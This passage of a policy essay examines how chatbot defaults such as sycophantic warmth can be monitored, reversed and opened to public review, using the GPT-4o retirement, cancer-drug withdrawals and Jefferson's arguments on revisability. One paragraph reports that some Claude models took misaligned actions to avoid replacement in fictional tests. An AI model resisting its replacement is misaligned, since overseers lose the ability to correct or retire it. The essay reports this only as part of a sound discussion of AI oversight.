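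- **The threshold moves.** In 2003 the Service agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. After it stopped counting Alaskan birds in 2008, simple subtraction gave a new threshold of 5.25 million, which in simulations made closures 70% more frequent. The Service chose 4.75 million to keep the frequency as before. This was a reasonable and public correction, but hunters' interests would have pushed the same way.
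- **Nobody defines it.** A 2013 plan called for joint criteria for changing a season in "extreme" conditions. Ten years later, the work had not begun.

Officials can also ignore a trigger, as they arguably did with the Colorado River's sand in 2021, though they had a good reason that the protocol's measurements did not capture. Gaming the measurements is another risk, and it is greater for companies than for duck managers, who cannot easily inflate a survey's duck count.

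### A trigger for agreeableness

Suppose a company makes its chatbot readier to take the user's side in personal quarrels, and keeps a holdout group on the old level of agreement. Any of the measures discussed under early indicators could feed a trigger, and satisfaction with friends is one that an outside body could survey directly. Such a trigger might look like this:

| Part | Commitment | Guard against failure |
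|---|---|---|
| Measure | Satisfaction with friends, surveyed every three months in both groups | An outside body runs the survey and keeps its dates and questions from the product team |
| Threshold | The new default's users score at least 0.05 standard deviations worse | The company publishes in advance how often this would happen by chance |
| Response | Restore the old level of agreement within 30 days | The company may decline only by publishing its reasons |
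| Person accountable | A named executive outside the product team | The executive reports publicly each time, even if the threshold is not reached |

The threshold of 0.05 is a quarter of the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks of a sycophantic chatbot. With 4,000 people answering in each group, the standard error is √(2/4,000), or about 0.022. A harmless default would reach the threshold in about 1.3% of surveys, so its chance of doing so at least once in eight surveys over two years is at most 10%. A true worsening of 0.10 would reach the threshold in about 99% of surveys, but a true worsening of 0.05 would reach it in only half, so a company that cares about harms that small needs more people or a lower threshold.

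The right to decline with published reasons leaves some discretion for cases where the survey breaks down or a rival's chatbot changes the behavior of the holdout group. But refusing would be conspicuous, and the executive would have to defend it under their own name. The survey dates need to stay secret because a company could otherwise have its chatbot encourage people to see their friends in the week before a survey, and then stop.

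If a harm takes years to show up in the survey, the company would have to tie the trigger to an early indicator instead.

No AI company is widely known to have published a trigger of this kind for a social effect. The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mainly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The nearest precedent was in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which graded models on their ability to persuade and barred the release of any that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. The grade was based on tests of the model and did not measure changes in users' opinions after release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

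## What can be undone, and how fast

A company can reverse a change to an AI *system* by restoring its earlier default behavior, and a government can reverse a *rule* by repealing it or letting it expire. The *effect* on people's beliefs, habits and relationships may remain after both reversals.

An AI system can usually be reversed faster than its effects on people. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours in April 2025, whereas the FDA took about four years to withdraw the drug Makena after a clear trial result. Nobody can schedule when the effects on people will be reversed. Some beliefs respond to new information. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, later corrections undid the effect of conspiracy arguments. Habits are harder to reverse, because someone who has stopped calling friends has to start again, and the friends may no longer be interested.

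Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warmer chatbot raises loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After a year the company restores the old version, and the effect, now 0.12, halves every six months. Adding up the extra loneliness month by month gives

before the rollback: ½ × 12 × 0.12 = 0.72
after the rollback: 0.12 × 6 / ln 2 ≈ 1.04

Almost 60% of the harm comes after the company has fixed its software. If the effect halved every two months instead, the share would be about a third. A company that stops its surveys on the day of the rollback can't tell how fast the effect is fading, so it should keep surveying both the affected users and the holdout group for at least another year.

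### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that there was no transition period and that old conversations reopened in GPT-5. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models. OpenAI did not present the change as a correction of GPT-4o's warmth, although a few days earlier it had admitted that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

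People who liked GPT-4o lost a familiar personality overnight. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It was back by August 12, and he said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work.

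Families began suing OpenAI in August. In October, Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o but that it was harming others, and he promised to keep it for paying adults, The Decoder reported. Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model.

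On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Campaigners replied that the 0.1% figure was low because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all.

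This time OpenAI did not give way. More than thirty people held a vigil outside its offices two weeks after the retirement, and the main petition had 23,930 signatures by October. OpenAI may have kept to the second withdrawal because users had some warning and a warmer replacement, or because few of them were left. It may also have decided to put up with the complaints.

### Attachment as a cost of reversal

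Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or creative projects. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts called the change "forced" or "imposed", and 52% of those used the language of rights.

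These are associations, and the posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had already taken a side by posting under #keep4o. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the anger came from how OpenAI removed the model, which a company can change, and part from the loss itself, which is harder to avoid. The reaction may also differ between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) reports that, in a small sample of 150 posts, Japanese users mostly wrote about loss, while English-speaking users posted more anger, criticism and memes.

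Users of companion apps had grieved this way before. Lai cites research on Replika, whose users likened the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 to their companion's death, and on Soulmate, where some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere after the app closed. Some people who lose a chatbot also lose real help. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she thought that isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some would grieve for it as for a friend.

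A company may want to remove a warm default because it makes some people dependent on the chatbot. Those people will probably protest the most when the company removes it, but people whom the chatbot has helped will protest too. A petition would include signatures from both groups, so the number of signatures is poor evidence about whether the default was good for people.

Users also take time to become attached to a model. They had the flattering update of April 2025 for days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when GPT-5 replaced it. Although the two cases differ in many other ways, they fit the idea that withdrawing a version becomes more painful with each month of delay in the feedback loop.

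Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, while paying users could keep it until February 2026. OpenAI could have learned more from this by surveying both groups before and after each date, which would have allowed a comparison like the one Braghieri and colleagues made between colleges. Paying users differ from free ones, so the surveys would have given only rough evidence on whether people who lose a warm chatbot go back to their friends or become lonelier.

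### Copies, rivals and customers

In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, under a license that would let anyone use and modify it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. 量子位 reports that the coalition based its case on OpenAI's 2024 safety document, which rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy as low. The same document rated the risk from persuasion, the category closest to slow social effects, as medium.

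As with GPT-2, OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it had published the weights, and any business could keep serving downloaded copies to the public. Publishing only a reserved, neutral model would not help much, because other people could make it warmer, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model.

A behavior can also spread without the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were trying to build their own GPT-4o by training a substitute on the original's replies. AI companies train on far more model-written text, and the web text they collect now contains a great deal of it, so a withdrawn chatbot's manner could reappear in a later model. Filtering out flattering sentences may not prevent this. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's preferences, if both had started from the same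 base model. Nobody knows how much of a chatbot's manner survives in ordinary web text. A company that records the source and date of its training text could at least leave out text from the period when the faulty default was in use.

Rivals can keep offering what one company withdraws. The Guardian reported that users can copy a companion's memories and quirks to a rival's model such as Claude, though GPT-4o's admirers said nothing compared. Lai also found few posts about moving to another service. People may switch more readily when they want a general trait such as agreeableness, which any company can supply. If the users most drawn to flattery leave after a correction, the remaining users will look healthier on average even if nobody is better off. The company's surveys therefore need to include the people who left.

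Business customers also slow the withdrawal of a model, because many have built products that use it through OpenAI's API and need time to test a replacement. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a shorter period. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for the last two general versions of GPT-4o, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027.

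OpenAI can switch off a model in a day, but GPT-4o will have remained available in some form for 17 months after OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT. During that time, anyone who preferred its personality could look for another company's app that still used it. This was a commercial retirement, and OpenAI would presumably move faster if it thought the model was dangerous. But a slow, disputed harm such as loneliness may never seem urgent enough to qualify for the safety exception.

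### Cancer drugs that doctors stopped using

Use can also fall before anyone changes the rule. Doctors can legally keep prescribing a cancer drug that has lost its accelerated approval for one disease but is still on sale for another. *Changes in Oncology Medication Use After Withdrawal of Accelerated Approval* (Hwang, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2025) studied three such drugs in four groups of patients, using insurance claims covering 762,752 people.

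*Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* (The ASCO Post) reports that use of cancer drugs whose accelerated approval was later withdrawn grew until their confirmatory trials failed, then declined. Monthly use of atezolizumab in breast cancer, for example, rose by 16 patients per million before the negative findings and fell by 28 per million after them. Formal withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after the negative results. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) instead dates the declines from the withdrawal, but also quotes the researchers as saying that use responded quickly to the failed trials.

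An earlier study, *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It followed 4,342 patients with cancers for which the FDA had approved a drug that later lost its approval. Those drugs accounted for 35.5% of new treatments before the negative trial and 15.7% between the trial and the withdrawal of approval.

| Drug and cancer | Share of new treatments before the negative trial | Share between trial and withdrawal | Months from trial to withdrawal |
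|---|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, breast | 24.1% | 8.6% | 3 |
| Atezolizumab, bladder | 39.7% | 12.8% | 36 |
| Nivolumab, liver | 55.6% | 20.3% | 22 |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach | 71.4% | 38.6% | 37 |

The table leaves out a fifth drug use, in lung cancer, because its approval ended before the trial appeared in print.

Doctors clearly responded to the evidence, but only partly. During a gap of about three years, more than a third of the stomach cancer patients in the table who started a new treatment still got a drug that had failed its trial. Doctors seem to pay more attention to clinical guidelines than to the FDA's label. ConcertAI's *Real-world use of accelerated approval oncology drugs subsequently withdrawn* found few new prescriptions after most withdrawals. But in small-cell lung cancer, where the guidelines still included pembrolizumab, 41 patients started it after the withdrawal,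 compared with 27 before.

Published evidence would probably change chatbot use less than it changes the use of cancer drugs. A cancer patient has a doctor who reads trial results and an insurer who may refuse to pay for a drug that doesn't work. An adult choosing a chatbot usually has neither, and may enjoy the trait that a study finds harmful. The evidence would probably have more influence on schools, employers and parents, who choose chatbots for other people.

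### Design choices that keep reversal cheap

The simplest precaution is to keep the old version. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to store the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of offering models to users grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A company that released a model every two months and kept each one available for two years would be running 12 at once.

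Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception by continuing to offer it to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every future model. Most companies could reasonably store every model and keep only the latest one or two versions ready to serve. An old model lacks later knowledge and security fixes, so after a year or two it may be better to retrain the current model to the old level of warmth.

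AI models might one day make their own replacement harder. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that promising to preserve its models will reduce such behavior.

A second option is to give the new default an expiry date. Users who know it is on trial may rely on it less, which would make it easier to withdraw, though that is a guess. But people who would gain most from steady support can't count on it. The trial may also understate the effects of a permanent default if people hold back because they expect to lose it.

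Advance notice makes the loss of an old default easier on users but prolongs any harm the default is doing. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, far less than business customers got. If the company in the invented example at the start gave everyone six months' notice, its last step would take 6 months instead of 1, and the whole loop would take 27 months instead of 22. A compromise is to close the old default to new users immediately and give existing users a few months to move away from it. Something similar happened with most of the cancer drugs in ConcertAI's data, for which new prescriptions largely stopped. The company would have to run two defaults for a while, and the people exposed longest would be the last to leave.

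Delaying an open release keeps withdrawal possible while the company looks for slow effects. But if it waited two years for results from a holdout group, the model would be badly out of date by the time anyone could download it. Small businesses would lose a cheap tool, and researchers would lose an open model of the kind that trials like that of Kirk and colleagues depend on. Giving selected researchers early access would reduce that loss. The delay would achieve little if a competitor had already published a similar model.

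Reversing a change takes something from people who liked it and were doing well with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 users, 80 gain 1 point of well-being from a warmer chatbot and 20 lose 6 points each. The total is 80 − 120 = −40, so restoring the old default is better than keeping the new one. Letting people choose would be better than either if at least 7 of the 20 harmed users switched back, because the remaining 13 would lose 78 points in total, less than the 80 gained by the others. If the harmed users are also the most attached to the warmer chatbot, fewer than 7 may switch. OpenAI offered something close to this choice for the six months when paying users could still select GPT-4o, and it could check whether the users who kept selecting it were the ones it had reason to worry about.

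## Revisability as a ground of democratic legitimacy

Letting people choose between defaults, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4o, doesn't settle every dispute about those defaults. If chatbots start telling people which party to vote for, those who object will live under the resulting government whether or not they use a chatbot. Political theorists have long asked what makes it fair for a vote to bind the people who lost it. One common answer is that the losers can reopen the question later. A decision has *revisability* if the people subject to it can effectively have it changed.

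### From Jefferson to democratic experimentalism

Thomas Jefferson made an early version of the argument in a letter to James Madison on September 6, 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation cannot bind the next. To work out how long a generation lasts, he calculated from a French mortality table that half of the people over 21 on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires" after that time, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

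Jefferson expected the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and public councils are taken over by factions and corrupted by bribery.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people stop asking who should rule and ask instead how to organize institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He thought the mark of a democracy was that citizens could remove a government without bloodshed. On this view, an election gives voters a way to correct a mistake, but it doesn't prove the winners right.

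Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied how democracies collapse, described democracy as government *pro tempore*, for a limited time. People who lose an election tolerate a government they dislike because they can try again at the next one. Linz also saw a drawback, since politicians with a few years in office have little time for problems that take decades to solve.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to individual decisions. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), they argue that decisions should be provisional, meaning open to later challenge. One reason is that people make mistakes. Another is that citizens who disagree with a decision will accept it more readily if they have some chance of reversing it.

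Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel's *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998) describes institutions that would make revision routine. Local bodies try their own solutions to a shared problem and report the results. A central body compares the results and revises the general standard accordingly.

Together these writers support an argument with four premises:

1. People reasonably disagree about a decision, and those who make it may be wrong.
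2. The decision binds its opponents too.
3. It is fair to ask people to live under a rule they reject only if they keep a real chance of changing it.
4. The chance is real only if opponents can see what the rule does, get the question reopened, and put it to someone the winners don't control.

If all four hold, a contested decision binds its opponents fairly only if they can later reopen it.

### How well the premises hold

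Disagreement about values gives opponents a claim to power because research can't settle it. The possibility of error alone doesn't give them that claim, since a company with excellent researchers could find and correct its own mistakes.

Whether a chatbot's default "binds" anyone is debatable, since ignoring it carries no legal penalty and users can turn many defaults off. The premise is more plausible for behavior that users can't change. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An adult who wants a devoted companion and finds this rule paternalistic can't switch it off.

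Losers don't always need another chance. Two friends who toss a coin for the last theater ticket don't owe each other a second toss, because both agreed to the method and the toss settles the matter. But a rule keeps applying, including to people who had no say in it. By Jefferson's reasoning, a rule loses its authority once most of the people under it arrived after it was made. He put that point at 19 years. A chatbot whose users double in a year would reach it in one, although new users, unlike new generations, chose to join.

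People may also accept defeat for other reasons. Tom Tyler's research on Americans' dealings with police and courts found that they accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair and somebody listened. A company could offer users both without ever changing a decision. That would probably calm them, but being listened to politely is not a good reason to accept a decision that was never open to change.

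A later review is worth nothing to some of the people who lose the first decision. If the users who want a blunt chatbot are 5% of the total and always will be, they will lose every review. An opt-out would help them more than a review date.

It is also easy to create a chance that exists only on paper. Suppose a rule costs its opponents 10 points a year for ten years, with a review after three. The review reverses the rule only if its effects are visible by then and the reviewers are willing to act on them, so the opponents' expected loss is

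30 + 70 × (1 − chance effects are visible × chance reviewers act).

With an 80% chance of seeing the effects and a 50% chance of acting on them, they lose 72 points instead of the 100 they would lose without a review. If the effects are slow, so that the chance of seeing them is only 10%, the loss is 96.5. If the effects are plain but the rule's supporters run the review and would act only 5% of the time, the loss is 97.2. Either fault alone makes the right to a review nearly worthless. Jefferson's complaint about repeal was mostly about who controls the review. Slow social effects are also hard to see, and holding a vote doesn't change that.

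### Late remedies, stability and rights

Revision comes too late for the people a rule has already harmed. A teenager who drifts away from friends because of a chatbot gains little from a better default two years later, since the harm can continue after the rule changes. Revisability is still a fair defense when some new rule has to be in force, since a permanent rule would have harmed the same teenager and everybody after. The defense is weaker when the company could have kept its old default. The more lasting the possible damage, the less a promise of later revision can justify, and for serious risks a company needs people's consent before it introduces the change.

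Madison raised the problem of stability in his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that a constitution under constant revision would lose the respect that age gives it, would breed factions, and might leave a gap with no government. If ordinary laws expired, property rights would expire with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. The uncertainty would favor the shrewd over everyone else. Madison also pointed out that debts can benefit the unborn, as when a country borrows to repel an invasion, so later generations can fairly help to repay them. Jefferson's strongest argument was that bad laws are hard to repeal, but Madison replied that the same obstacles would make good laws hard to renew.

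Most of these objections apply to laws that lapse, but a rule can stay in force while people review it. A known date can even help those who rely on a rule. Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*, argues that a sunset clause on a transfer of power promotes legal certainty because it sets a timetable. Chatbot users would probably find a review every two years less unsettling than changes that can arrive in any week.

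Madison's alternative was tacit assent, which counts people who don't object to a law as agreeing to it. Otherwise, he argued, every newcomer would have to approve every law, and even majority rule would have no basis. A company could make the same argument about people who keep using its chatbot. But silence is poor evidence of agreement if people don't know what has changed, and OpenAI did not announce in advance the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

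The argument for revisability requires that voting, free speech and access to evidence be protected from revision, because a majority that voted to abolish elections would permanently take away the losers' second chance. Germany's constitution puts its democratic principles and human dignity beyond amendment. People can still dispute which rights belong on such a list, and a long list would let today's majority entrench its opinions as rights.

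A protected list of rules for chatbots should include bans on encouraging suicide and on misleading people about their maker's record. It should not include rules on warmth, flattery or political advice.

### How often companies revise their norms

By these standards, AI companies' norms are very easy for the companies themselves to revise. OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explained that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices that shape a model's behavior. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is the source for the later revisions below, except the reorganization of October 2026.

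| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Principles for AI agents that act in the world; a new top level of authority; some changes from public input |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; "Respect real-world ties" |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer rules on how the chatbot relates to teenagers; guidance on false premises |
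| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most style rules removed |

That makes at least seven versions in two and a half years. The last five came out about three and a half months apart on average, too close together for a two-year study of one version to finish before the next appeared.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually prompts a change to the Spec: public feedback, problems staff notice in development and testing, changes in the company's other policies, and new products or abilities. The list doesn't include measured effects on users over months, although some could arrive as public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves it.

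OpenAI also changes ChatGPT's manner without revising the Spec. The release notes show no revision of the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, but in that time OpenAI made the chatbot's default personality more conversational on January 22 and its replies "more measured and grounded" on February 10, then adjusted its tone or style twice in March and again in May. A lonely user might feel these changes more than most edits to the Spec, yet OpenAI describes each of them in a few sentences in the notes.

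Outsiders can follow revisions to the text with some effort. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor line by line and found that sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious had been removed. OpenAI classed such cuts as deletions of style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks loving humanity is more than a matter of style. Readers can argue about this in public, and OpenAI invited them to when it released the finished text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking where people disagree with the balance it struck.

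Anthropic has revised less often and more drastically. It published a list of principles for Claude in 2023, and in January 2026 replaced it with a long document that explains the reasons for the behavior the company wants. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand those reasons to apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the text, and expects to revise it again.

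Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "at best a second draft" and thinks it is far too early to make it hard to amend. Mowshowitz also notes that the document does not settle who is in charge of changing it. Anyone can copy and rewrite the text, but only Anthropic can change the version used to train Claude.

### Two experiments in public input

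In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Researchers turned the widely supported statements into principles, then trained one small model on those principles and another on Anthropic's own list.

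The two lists of principles overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability rights and credited this exercise. The effect on the product was real but small, given that a thousand people took part.

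OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that the company ran pilot studies of similar size. OpenAI then ran a larger study, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. An OpenAI reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and they disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

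If the 80% counts pairs of replies, participants disagreed with the model on roughly one of the six pairs in each prompt. That is fairly close agreement, since two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. But OpenAI acknowledges that its model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The average could also be the same whether everyone disliked a few of the Spec's answers or most people liked nearly all of them and a minority liked hardly any. In the second case, the minority would be permanent, and a periodic vote would do little for it.

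OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants, and separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher caught things the model missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person couldn't read responses from millions of people.

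Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company had decided beforehand that it would be less likely to change rules high in its hierarchy, which are also the ones users can't switch off. It did not show participants the final proposals. The next Spec came out 16 days after the announcement and included some of the changes.

OpenAI reports most of these limits itself and concedes that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. Its process shares another weakness with Anthropic's exercise, since both looked for views that most participants held. Anthropic's 2023 exercise left statements that divided participants out of the public's constitution, and OpenAI's proposals focused on preferences shared across the crowd. This is a sensible way to write rules people will like, but it sets aside the contested choices, where the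 losing side has the strongest claim to be heard.

Participants also judged single replies without seeing how any rule had affected people over a year, so two thousand opinions on whether a reply sounds kind can't show whether kind replies make people lonely.

### The company's power and the public's

Both companies have taken care to keep their models correctable, but users have no comparable power over the companies. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 Spec requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and Anthropic asks Claude to give top priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight.

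In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that the constitution gives users no rights, no appeal and no outside review. Nossel thinks Anthropic promises that Claude will mean well without promising that anyone can object when it doesn't. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that Anthropic's framing overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI behavior lies. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a training tool and not a source of legal liability, so a user could not sue Anthropic for departing from it.

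Anthropic did write one check on itself into the text. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, quotes a clause requiring Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This may well stop some abuses. But Anthropic also trains the model that interprets the clause, and can remove the clause from the next version.

Four changes would turn a company's power to revise into a public power to make it revise.

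| What the public needs | What exists now | What would make it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Public norms with many reasons, but short notes on changes of tone | Reasons and evidence for every significant change to a default, and for each proposal rejected |
| A fixed review date | None | A date set when the norm takes effect, late enough for evidence to arrive |
| Standing to demand a review | Anyone can send comments | A set number of users, or outsiders with evidence of harm, can force an early review |
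| A body able to order change | Company staff decide | An independent panel can order a return to the previous default |

None of these works well without the others. The European Citizens' Initiative gives people standing but no binding power. A million EU citizens can ask the European Commission for a law, and the Commission must give reasons for its answer but can decline. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, can order Meta to restore a single post, but its advice on Meta's rules is not binding. Nossel, who sits on that board, calls its powers "sharply limited" but still thinks Anthropic should have something like it.

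If signatures were the only way to demand a review, the process would favor defaults that users enjoy. People who love a chatbot will organize, as GPT-4o's admirers did, but people who have lost touch with friends because of one probably won't. Letting researchers or a parents' group demand a review based on published evidence would balance this.

The panel should have a narrow power, such as choosing between the new default and the old one, which the company has already built and tested. The company would still write new norms. The panel's members could be residents chosen by lottery, and an independent body could present them with the evidence from a holdout group. Governments should not pick the members if the norm concerns politics. A company could agree by contract to follow the panel's decisions, which would avoid some of the legal trouble that a state order about a chatbot's speech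 would cause. Kouroutakis suggests sunset clauses for new authorities that are controversial or experimental. The panel would be both, so it should have an expiry date.

Dorf and Sabel would add comparison between companies. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. If companies with different norms measured the same outcomes among their users, a panel reviewing one company could compare its results with the others'. The companies' users would also differ in other ways, so this comparison would supplement a holdout group but could not replace it.

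### The case that users can leave

A private company could reply that it owes the public none of this. A government needs elections because citizens can't easily escape its laws, whereas someone who dislikes ChatGPT can use Claude tomorrow. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses *voice* and *exit* in 1970, and customers usually hold companies accountable through exit.

The argument is stronger than critics of AI companies tend to admit. A market can serve people who disagree. If 70% of users want a warm chatbot and 30% want a blunt one, two companies can satisfy everyone, while a single rule chosen by vote leaves 30% with a chatbot they dislike. The companies do offer some variety. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and thinks the gap has, if anything, widened. A public panel might push every chatbot toward the same inoffensive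 average.

Exit is also faster and easier than voice. A user can cancel a subscription in a minute without majority support, and a company notices a fall in subscriptions long before a panel finishes hearing evidence.

But people leave over what they notice and dislike. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery brings people back, so competition can reward a harmful default. People also can't easily switch to something better if every large company has made the same choice. And some of those harmed aren't users and so can't leave, such as someone who never gets an apology from a friend because a chatbot took the friend's side.

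Exit, meaning users' freedom to switch products, is therefore a good safeguard for norms about tone, length and humor, where users can judge the results and bear them themselves. It works poorly for political advice and for anything that slowly changes how people treat one another. Even there, a company with 2% of a country's users can reasonably tell its critics to go elsewhere, because its choices don't affect most people's lives. A company whose chatbot half the country consults can't, and the duty to accept outside review should begin somewhere between those two shares.
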